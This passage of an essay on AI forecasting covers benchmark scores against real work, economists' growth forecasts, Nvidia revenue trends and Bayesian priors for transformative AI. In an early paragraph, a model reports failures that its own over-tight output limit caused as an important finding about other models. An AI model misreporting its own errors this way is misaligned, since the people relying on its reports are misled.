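The long-run trend in time horizons was conservative in direction, since it proved too low both times. The bolder forecasters were right that progress would speed up but overestimated by how much. Cotra's January forecast, which started from the long-run trend and moved a little towards the recent one, was more accurate than the long-run trend alone, though it may end the year no closer than her later revision. This is only one modest success in one year, but the results of the forecasting competitions also support this kind of cautious adjustment.

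### Does success on benchmarks carry over to real work?

Someone could forecast benchmark scores perfectly and still be far too optimistic about what AI will do for an employer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests of AI on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects and designing graphics. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task.

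The models made some mistakes that few benchmarks would catch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs never produced an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's house style.

An AI that scores 65% may be able to do much less than 65% of the job. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65%, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 90%, it does so about 35% of the time, and at 99%, about 90% of the time. Steady improvement could therefore have almost no effect on employment for years and then suddenly have a large one. Epoch has seen this on a small scale. It dropped the task of making basic charts from the test because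 Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. Naam calculates that the 80%-success time horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and Google. METR found that its own agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole and not just by automatic tests.

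The same trend can lead forecasters to underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how well it will do at work. Forecasters prefer questions that a computer can score, and companies can most easily train their models on the same kind of problem. Past underestimates of benchmark scores are therefore some evidence that AI will keep beating expectations in software and mathematics, but not that it will do so across the whole economy.

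### How much can a few years prove?

Most of the forecasts that proved too low were wrong for the same few reasons. Companies spent far more on computing power than most people expected, and then reasoning models arrived. Forecasters who didn't foresee those two developments were likely to be too low on mathematics, coding and time horizons all together.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

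*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · ρ)

independent errors. Nobody knows the true correlation here, but with six errors and a correlation of 0.7 the answer is 1.3. Six misses in the same direction would be fairly convincing if they were independent, since six coin tosses all come up the same way only about 3% of the time. One or two misses are not.

The forecasts that were too low also come from a single period in which progress was speeding up, and any trend fitted before a speed-up will look too cautious during it. A later check can reverse that verdict. Von Foerster's population curve looked conservative after 27 years but later proved billions of people too high.

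Forecasters could get better evidence by specifying their trends now and scoring them later. Starting from a time horizon of 40 hours in late November 2026, the doubling times that METR found for data since 2019, 2023 and 2024 imply horizons of about 160, 325 and 870 hours by the end of 2027. The highest forecast is more than five times the lowest, which is just enough to tell the two apart with a measurement that could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

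## Should a baseline extend the economy's trend or AI's?

Extending the economy's trend gives growth of 2 or 3% a year for decades, while extending AI's gives machines that can do software tasks that take a person a year by 2028 to 2030, and much other computer work soon after if AI's other abilities improve at similar rates. Neither forecast assumes a surprise, but the two are hard to reconcile. About two-thirds of American output goes to workers, and perhaps half of that pays for cognitive work, so it is hard to see how growth could stay at 2% if machines took over so much of that work.

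One forecast is about dollars and the other is about hours of human work, so they conflict only if AI that can do most cognitive work would raise output a great deal. Many economists doubt that it would, and they have a good precedent. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's comparison of a modern desktop computer with the best machines of the early 1970s, which had about a hundred-millionth of its power. Computing power therefore grew more than 40% a year for half a century while American income per person kept growing at about 2%, so someone who extended both trends in 1970 would have been right about both.

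### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. It described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

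- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can cut years of research to months or days.

An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast for yearly growth in American output.

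| Group | Main forecast, 2025–29 | Main forecast, 2045–49 | If progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' median of 2.5% is close to the 2.4% average for 2021 to 2025 but higher than most official and private forecasts. Karger and colleagues give typical baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, although the two long-run forecasts they list are 1.3% and 1.6%. Of the nine medium-run forecasts, only the White House budget office's, at 2.8%, is above 2.5%.

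Going by these medians, an economist who became certain of rapid AI progress would raise the long-run forecast by just one percentage point. Karger and colleagues find that people disagree about the economy in 2050 mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore leave most of the dispute unresolved.

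The economists most often explained their forecasts by pointing to the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some told the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Others thought rapid progress might hurt output by leading many people to stop working.

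Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The 39% chance of slow progress looks too high now. METR's time horizon passed a working day in February 2026 and reached about a working week by November, so AI is probably already beyond the slow scenario in software. However, METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, and robots are further behind. Even so, the economists would have little reason to change their growth forecasts much, because they expect only modest growth even in the rapid scenario.

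### How a huge gain in ability can add little to output

Suppose a lawyer needs one hour to draft a contract and another to negotiate it, and so finishes four contracts in an eight-hour day. AI then speeds up the drafting but can't help with the negotiating.

| Speed of drafting | Contracts per day | Share of the day spent negotiating |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.0 | 50% |
| 2 times faster | 5.3 | 67% |
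| 10 times faster | 7.3 | 91% |
| 100 times faster | 7.9 | 99% |
| Instant | 8.0 | 100% |

The first doubling of drafting speed raises the lawyer's output by a third, but going from 10 times faster to 100 times faster raises it by only 9%, because by then negotiation makes up almost all the cost of a contract. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which the tasks that machines can't improve come to dominate costs. AI's drafting speed could still follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale when the lawyer's output had almost stopped growing.

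Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* gives a general formula, simplified from work by the economist Benjamin Jones. If a fraction ρ of the work can't be automated and AI does the rest λ times faster, productivity rises by a factor of

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

However large λ becomes, the result never exceeds 1/ρ. In the example ρ is one half, so output can at most double.

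In a real economy, people can partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, allow for this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an unlimited amount of one still leaves output finite. If machines suddenly did some tasks in unlimited amounts, and those tasks had accounted for a share *s* of output, total output would rise by a factor of

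(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of output) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which gives a surprisingly small gain of about 19% from automating all cognitive work (they report 18%). Spread over 20 years, it would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth.

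The figure is small partly because the calculation holds the amount of all other work fixed. The lawyer's output, by contrast, doubled only because the hours saved on drafting went into negotiating. If everyone who lost cognitive work moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%, or 2 percentage points a year for 20 years. Many would do their new jobs less well, as an accountant might if she became an electrician, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates.

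These results help explain the economists' forecasts. In the survey, rapid progress makes the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the main forecast, which is within the range of 19% to 48%. But the rapid scenario includes robots that can help in any home or factory, which would remove many of the remaining weak links. The survey's 3.5% therefore looks low unless companies take decades to adopt the technology, as many of the economists expect.

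### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which better machines take over more tasks, including research, and the extra research leads to better machines. They ran it with two rates of improvement. The first comes from American business as a whole, where they estimate that machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. The second comes from the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

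| | AI continues the past | The whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Does income become infinite? | Not for at least 75 years, if ever | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the first case growth accelerates, but so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at a constant 2%. Later growth depends on whether machines can eventually do everything. Growth explodes if they can, but if 3% of tasks always need people, it falls towards the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. The two paths look the same for about 75 years, so even with a very long record of steady growth, we couldn't tell which one the economy was on.

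These numbers are fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over each year, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6-point gap falls to 0.1 points. The faster case, like Roodman's model of world output, starts at about twice the actual growth rate. The results have also changed between versions. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the faster case reaches 13% instead of almost 10%.

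### Does the past include anything like AI?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that Jones and Tonetti's model, calibrated on more than 40 years of data, gives too little weight to what the last three to five years have revealed about AI. Some of the model's constants, such as how much extra research spending speeds up new ideas, might change as AI improves. The reply also lists several possibilities that the model leaves out. Companies could aim their research at the worst bottlenecks, because removing those would pay best. AI could improve AI faster than it improves other technologies. And companies could build as many digital workers as they could afford, which would relieve the shortage of human labour that holds growth back. Jones and Tonetti's next version, later the same month, still included none of these features.

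The historical record is good evidence about AI that helps researchers but weak evidence about AI that replaces them. An economist could answer that earlier inventions also automated parts of research without changing long-run growth. But those inventions left the rest of the work to researchers, who still limited the speed of progress. AI that does the whole job would remove that limit, and there are no historical examples of this. Even according to the reply, suggesting improvements is much easier than building a better model.

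Weak links don't rule out explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model with this result. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner than Jones does.

Windows on Theory uses METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly AI could take over people's tasks. If the share of an occupation's tasks that take a person longer than *T* is proportional to 1/*T*, then the share left for people halves each time AI's horizon doubles. With a doubling every six months, AI would go from doing half of the tasks to doing 97% of them in two years. In the formula with ρ, that would make each worker 16 times as productive if AI's speed is no constraint.

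The post calls its assumption "very rough and not really justified", and the assumption leaves out the time companies take to adopt new tools. It also implies that the past year's growth in METR's horizon, about eightfold, removed seven-eighths of the software work that people still had to do, which is hard to believe. Naam's estimates of AI's horizon on real work at OpenAI and Google, both under 20 minutes, don't suggest a reduction that large.

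Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so the share left for people halved about every 40 years. A forecaster who expects explosive growth soon must believe that this halving time will fall to a few years or less. AI trends give some reason to expect a fall, but nobody has measured how quickly a longer time horizon reduces the share of paid work that people do.

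### Extending Nvidia's revenue

Another way to connect the two trends is through money. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) used the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to estimate when AI would be able to do all remote work. Nvidia publishes its accounts every quarter, and its customers include the big technology companies as well as AI laboratories.

Erdil next set an endpoint, the annual wages paid worldwide for jobs that people can do from home. Workers receive about 60% of American output, and these jobs account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer remote jobs.

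If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But Erdil wrote that annualised revenue had grown linearly since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. He expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled. He pointed to internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since then, after inflation. His median estimate for the automation of all remote work was about 20 years, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

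Revenue has since followed the exponential much more closely than the straight line. Nvidia (2025) reported $57.0 billion for the quarter ending in October 2025, up 62% from about $35 billion a year earlier. Starting from there, the straight line gives $75 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, and the exponential gives roughly $113 billion to $132 billion. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion for that quarter. Annual growth rose from 62% to 103% over the past year, whereas Erdil's rule predicted that it would slow because revenue had doubled.

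That clearly contradicts the forecast of a slowdown so far, though two years of data can't refute a forecast about the next 20. Growth may already be easing. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, a 12% rise after a 20% rise the quarter before. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects growth of about 75% in its next financial year. The table repeats Erdil's calculation using the latest quarter's revenue, which amounts to $463 billion a year.

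| If revenue | It reaches $20 trillion in |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing 103% a year | Early 2032 |
| Grows 75% a year | Mid-2033 |
| Grows 103% at first, with the rate falling 30% at each doubling | The early 2040s |
| Rises by the same dollar amount as in the past year | About 2110 |

The revenue at which AI would be doing all remote work is at least as uncertain as the growth rate. If AI did this work for a tenth of what people charge, the total would be $2 trillion a year, and revenue growing 103% a year would pass that level in late 2028. Computers are an example of how prices can fall this way. They became cheaper so quickly that, even though they spread everywhere, information technology's share of American output has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5% since 1985, according to a chart in Jones's slides.

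Chip sales also reflect what buyers hope AI will do. Companies could spend trillions on chips and find that AI still couldn't do most remote jobs. Erdil estimated in 2025 that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, and that this figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT's release even though models had become much more capable. He argued that revenue had so far grown because companies used more chips, not because each chip did more valuable work.

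### What the latest figures can show

*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that American output rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Business spending on AI was one of the reasons. But quarterly growth is erratic. The rate was 4% in one quarter of 2025 and 0.2% two quarters later.

Even the 4.3% depends heavily on measurement. The government's first estimate was 3.4%. According to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), software accounted for much of the increase in estimated investment, mainly because officials had revised their figures for software prices. If AI raised the economy's growth rate by one percentage point, output would be only 0.25% higher after one quarter, little more than the roughly 0.2% that the revision added to estimated output.

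Building data centres also counts as output, whether or not the AI inside them does useful work. Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide to whether AI is helping people produce more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and by 2.4% over the past year. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

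In the same release, workers' share of output was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A rising share for capital is one of the signs Nordhaus suggested looking for. But in Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, so most of the shift came before AI could do much office work.

These figures fit the economists' forecast of 2.5% growth very well. They count against Jones and Tonetti's faster case, in which growth would already be well above 4% a year. They are much weaker evidence against explosive growth in the 2030s, because a process that leads to it could barely show up in the data at first.

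For example, Windows on Theory suggests treating AI as extra workers whose number, adjusted for quality, grows fourfold a year. Suppose AI does the work of 100,000 people in a labour force of 160 million, and output rises with the 0.6 power of the number of workers. After three years, AI does the work of 6.4 million people and has raised output by 2.4%, less than one percentage point a year. After five years it has raised output by 35%, and after six it has more than doubled it. An economist who expects weak links would reject this example because it assumes that AI workers can fully replace people, but the two sides' forecasts for the first three years are nearly the same.

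### Is output the right thing to measure?

Windows on Theory argues that if AI changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, the change will show up in GDP. That is probably true, but it might take a long time. World output grew by little more than half a percent a year in the 18th century, when inventors were already building steam engines and spinning machines. Someone who judged those machines by their effect on world output would have recognized their importance very late.

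Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should care most about when people lose the ability to influence how AI turns out, and that this could happen before economic output grows unusually fast. A company or government might gain decisive power from AI, or lose control of it, while most businesses were still working out how to use it. In that case, faster growth would come too late to serve as a warning.

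Weak links make this worry more serious. Jones argues that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm. An economy has to improve nearly every link in the chain to produce far more, but an attacker needs to break only one. His example is AI that is superhuman at software engineering but at little else. It could add only a few percent to output and could still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. So an economist can expect 2% growth for decades and still expect AI to become dangerous within years.

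Output can also rise enormously while most people become poorer. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows more than 18% a year after AI can do most work, but wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. GDP may miss much of what people gain. Conversable Economist suggests that decades of extra healthy life could matter more than any effect of AI on growth. Some survey respondents doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure after very rapid progress, since it was unclear whether GDP would include production in space or whether the United States would still exist.

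Output is still the right measure for many purposes. A finance ministry forecasting tax revenue for the next five years should start from growth of 2 or 3%, because tax revenue depends on output and that trend has held through many major inventions. It should also give some probability to much faster growth. But a government deciding when it needs defences against AI-assisted hacking should start from trends in AI's abilities, because the danger depends on what AI can do and could arrive while growth is still 2%.

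The choice is hardest when the forecast defines transformative AI by its economic effect, such as when economic growth will pass 30% a year. The economy's trend measures the right quantity, but it comes from a period in which people always did the essential work. AI's trend reflects AI's growing ability to do that work, but nobody knows how to convert hours of software work into percentage points of growth. A forecaster can combine the two by estimating when AI will be able to do most work and then, separately, how fast the economy would grow afterwards, as Davidson did in 2021. The past five years have provided much more evidence for the first estimate than the second.

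## Is fast AI progress too wild to believe?

Many people reject forecasts of transformative AI before they look at the evidence, because an economy growing 30% a year, or machines that can do nearly everyone's job, sounds too strange to take seriously. Karnofsky had the same first reaction and calls it reasonable. In 2021 he proposed expressing it as a probability. He suggests that when a claim sounds too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, college has thrived for hundreds of years, so it seems very unlikely to become obsolete in the next ten. The simple view gives us a prior, the probability of the claim before we weigh the specific evidence for it. We can then ask whether the evidence is strong enough to overcome the prior.

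Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it arrived, he thought there was at least an even chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he thought there was at least an even chance that whatever took over could create a stable civilization across the galaxy. Multiplying the two-thirds chance by these two even chances gives about one in six. He summed up his view as a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another.

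### How much evidence does a wild claim need?

The rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true / chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of people who have it and 5% of people who don't. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/5, or 18. A positive result raises the odds of having the disease from 1/999 to 18/999, which is still less than a 2% chance. A second positive result multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises the chance to about 24%, provided the two tests' errors are independent.

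Now suppose the prior for a wild claim is 1 in 1,000, and someone wants to give it a 15% chance. The odds have to go from 1/999 to 15/85:

(15/85) / (1/999) ≈ 176

So the evidence must be about 176 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The table shows the same calculation for other priors.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 15% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 17 |
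| 1 in 1,000 | 176 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 17,600 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.8 million |

In Bayesian terms, the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence means that a claim with a low prior probability needs evidence we would almost never see unless the claim were true. Karnofsky accepts the saying but thinks transformative AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it sounds.

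The evidence can accumulate gradually. Eight independent observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, have a combined likelihood ratio of 256. But observations with a common cause add much less, and many of the AI results that beat expectations had the same causes.

### Is it suspicious to live in the most important century?

By definition, only one century can be the most important. If humans have existed for somewhere between 50,000 and 5 million years and will last about as long again, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so the prior probability that ours is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it could, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

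The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, makes a similar argument about people. He asks whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it, so he calls a time influential if a given amount of money, spent directly, can be expected to do a lot of good. He considers the claim that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come and we are equally likely to be any of them, the prior is 1 in 100 million. Raising it to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11 million. A good clinical trial whose result is just statistically significant has a ratio of about 3, and MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about AI can have a ratio millions of times higher.

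A tiny prior isn't always a serious obstacle. The chance that a shuffled pack of cards will come out in any particular order is about 1 in 10^68, but one look at the cards is enough to convince us of the order. If they were in perfect order, though, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the most influential time is "fishy" in this way, because bad reasoning could so easily produce it. People notice what is happening around them more than what happened long ago, and those who want action on a danger have a motive to exaggerate it. He cites Li Si, who told the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin more than 2,000 years ago that this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages" to conquer its rivals. (Qin did go on to unify China, so Li Si had a point.)

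The chance of a mistake limits the likelihood ratio. If people who think about such questions would wrongly conclude 5% of the time that their own century is special, then reaching that conclusion has a likelihood ratio of at most 20, which could raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to only about 2%.

Karnofsky's main reply is that if humanity has a very long future, we live extremely early in it, and early times are more likely to be important. If there is a 10% chance that people will launch a lasting galactic civilization within 10,000 years, spreading that chance evenly gives each century a 1 in 1,000 chance. MacAskill agrees with much of this. He says that humanity still lives on one planet, where one group can influence everyone else, and that economic growth is far faster than it can be for most of the future. In his view, anyone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of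 unusually fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within these 10,000 years, which also works out to 1 in 1,000 per century.

So the two of them can start from much the same prior but disagree about whether the evidence provides the remaining factor of 176. MacAskill also expects people to become more influential as they learn more. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and had never heard of most of the dangers we now worry about. We would rather that person had left the money to us, and people in 2400 may feel the same way about us.

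Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill's smallest priors also have a mathematical problem, because he calculates them as if the future population were certain to be enormous. Since its size is uncertain, we have to calculate the prior for each possible size and average the results, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. A million people are 1 in 7,700 of that generation, so this possibility alone contributes 1 in 77,000 to the prior that we are among the million most influential people from now on. MacAskill's figure for a future with a trillion trillion people was about 13 trillion times smaller.

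Transformative AI doesn't have to make this the most important century, which is the bigger problem with using this prior against AI forecasts. The industrial revolution changed the world enormously, but people could have predicted it without believing that the 19th century would be the most important of all. A better prior would be based on how often changes of that size happen.

There have been two transformations, agriculture and industry, in about 12,000 years. At that rate, the chance of another by 2100 is about 1%. But technology advances much faster now than it did in the Stone Age. When Davidson assumed that the chance of such a change is proportional to the technological progress made each year, he estimated an annual chance of about 1 in 130 for modern times. If that held until 2100, the chance of another would be about 44%. To reach Karnofsky's two-thirds, we would need evidence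 with a likelihood ratio of about 160 if we started from the first prior, and less than 3 if we started from the second. Two past cases are too few to show which prior is right, and the second is an upper limit for AI, since some other technology could bring about the change.

### What do seventy years of failure show?

Researchers have been trying to build general AI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what we should expect if all we knew was how long they had tried, how much effort they had put in, and that they hadn't yet succeeded. He defines AGI strictly, as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

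He began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. If we start out thinking that every possible daily chance of sunrise, from 0 to 1, is equally likely, the answer is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). By the end of 2020, AI researchers had failed for 64 years, so their chance of failing for one more was 65/66. The chance of failing for 16 more was

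65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high, because the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Counting months of effort instead of years raises the chance of success in the first ten years to 99%.

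He solved this by choosing a more sensible chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then after *n* years of failure the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*), assuming a middling setting for how quickly failure should change our minds. He settled on an *N* of about 300, with 100 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. He looked, for example, at 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for successes being easier to list than failures. He also looked at notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 a year. He considers all these comparisons weak.

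Davidson also questioned whether effort should be measured in years. If the number of AI researchers grows 11% a year, as in his central case, then about four-fifths of all AI research done by 2036 will have happened after 2020. He therefore tried counting each percentage increase in total research, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems, as a new attempt at AGI. The table shows the resulting chances of AGI by 2036.

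| How effort is measured | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research done | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson gave each measure a weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His best guesses for the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036 (range 1–18%), 13% by 2060 (3–25%) and 20% by 2100 (5–35%). Even if we start counting in 5000 BCE, because people may have been trying to automate their work since then, the year-based central estimate falls only from 4.2% to 3.1% when each year is weighted by its technological progress.

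A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's report, called the method useless, arguing that nobody can say what a "first trial" at building AGI would be, let alone give it a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that AI research isn't really a series of separate attempts. He tried models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years but came within a factor of two of his main model after a few decades, because by then only one step might remain.

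If we are sure that several steps remain, the chance of AGI soon is much lower. Applying Laplace's original rule separately to three unsolved problems gives only a 0.8% chance of AGI by 2036. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, because many uncertain events would all have to happen. Ten independent events with a 60% chance each will all happen only 0.6% of the time. But this result depends heavily on the events being independent. A breakthrough that solves one AI problem often helps with others, and multiplying the separate chances then gives far too low an answer.

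### How the past few years change the estimate

Nobody has built AGI by Davidson's strict definition. In Epoch AI's recent tests, even the best models fell short of what Epoch expects of its own employees. But AGI's boundary is getting harder to see. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers are clearly below it at first and clearly above it later, but they cross no sharp edge on the way.

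A few more years without AGI barely change the yearly odds. With an *N* of 300, the chance of success in the next year was 1 in 364 at the end of 2020 and will be 1 in 370 at the end of 2026. The chance of success by a fixed date falls faster, because less time remains. Davidson calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his 8% chance of AGI by 2036 would drop to 4.6%. The same adjustment lowers his figures for later dates to about 10% and 17%. The table's last column shows the likelihood ratio needed to get from these adjusted priors to Karnofsky's forecasts.

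| Year | Davidson in 2021 | If no AGI by 2025 | Karnofsky in 2021 | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 4.6% | 10% | 2.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | 10% | 50% | 9 |
| 2100 | 20% | 17% | 67% | 10 |

Ratios of 9 or 10 are substantial, but far below 176. Evidence about what AI systems can do, which Davidson deliberately left out, could provide ratios of that size. Since 2021, AI systems have gone from writing short pieces of code to finishing software tasks that take a person about a week. Someone might think this progress was five times more likely if AGI arrives by 2060 than if it doesn't, which would raise the 10% to about 35%. Someone who thinks it was 20 times more likely would go to nearly 70%. Investment has also grown quickly. Davidson's central case assumed that nobody would spend more than $1 billion on computing power for a single system by 2036, which looks low now that Nvidia's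 revenue exceeds $100 billion a quarter.

The same news can raise the odds for one date and lower them for another. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw a reasonable case that the year's results made full automation of AI research by 2033 more likely, because they supported extending METR's trend. But he thought the lack of unusually fast progress outweighed that argument. He concluded that automation before 2028 would now probably require a large breakthrough.

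### Growth of 2% can't last either

Another reason to find these forecasts too wild is that the world doesn't change that fast. Karnofsky says this makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. But besides appealing to the long history of growth, he argues that steady growth is itself a strange thing to expect for long.

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy keeps growing 2% a year for another 8,200 years. It would double about every 35 years, or roughly 234 times in all:

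1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Our galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Every atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. Robin Hanson made an earlier version of the argument, in which output doubles every 15 years for 10,000 years and so grows by a factor of 10^200.

One objection is that economic value can grow without using more material, because a better song or medicine can be worth more. Karnofsky reports in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that some of his readers thought growth on that scale was obviously impossible, while others asked why creativity couldn't keep improving life forever. His original essay allows that people might find a way to fit several of today's civilizations into each atom, but says this would take a more radical transformation than anything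 in history. Whether or not growth continues at this rate, the next 8,000 years won't look like the past 200.

Growth in energy use would reach physical limits much sooner. At 2.3% growth a year, energy use rises tenfold each century. The blog Do the Math calculates that covering all the world's land with 20%-efficient solar panels would supply about 600 times present use, and that growth would reach this limit in 275 years. However, economic output can grow without using more energy. MacAskill notes that the American economy grew by about 50% over 20 years with no increase in its energy use.

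The calculation shows that steady growth must end, but gives very little reason to expect it to end soon. If growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in a given century would be about 1.2%. An economist's forecast of 2% annual growth until 2100 implies that output will rise a little over fourfold, and the supply of atoms would not prevent that.

It also doesn't show that growth will speed up. Karnofsky lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as possible endings. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* uses Hanson's calculation to argue that growth rates will fall close to zero. If we gave Karnofsky's three endings equal chances, the chance of an explosion in a given century would be only about 0.4%. An explosion would also reach the same limits quickly, within about 250 years if the economy doubled every year.

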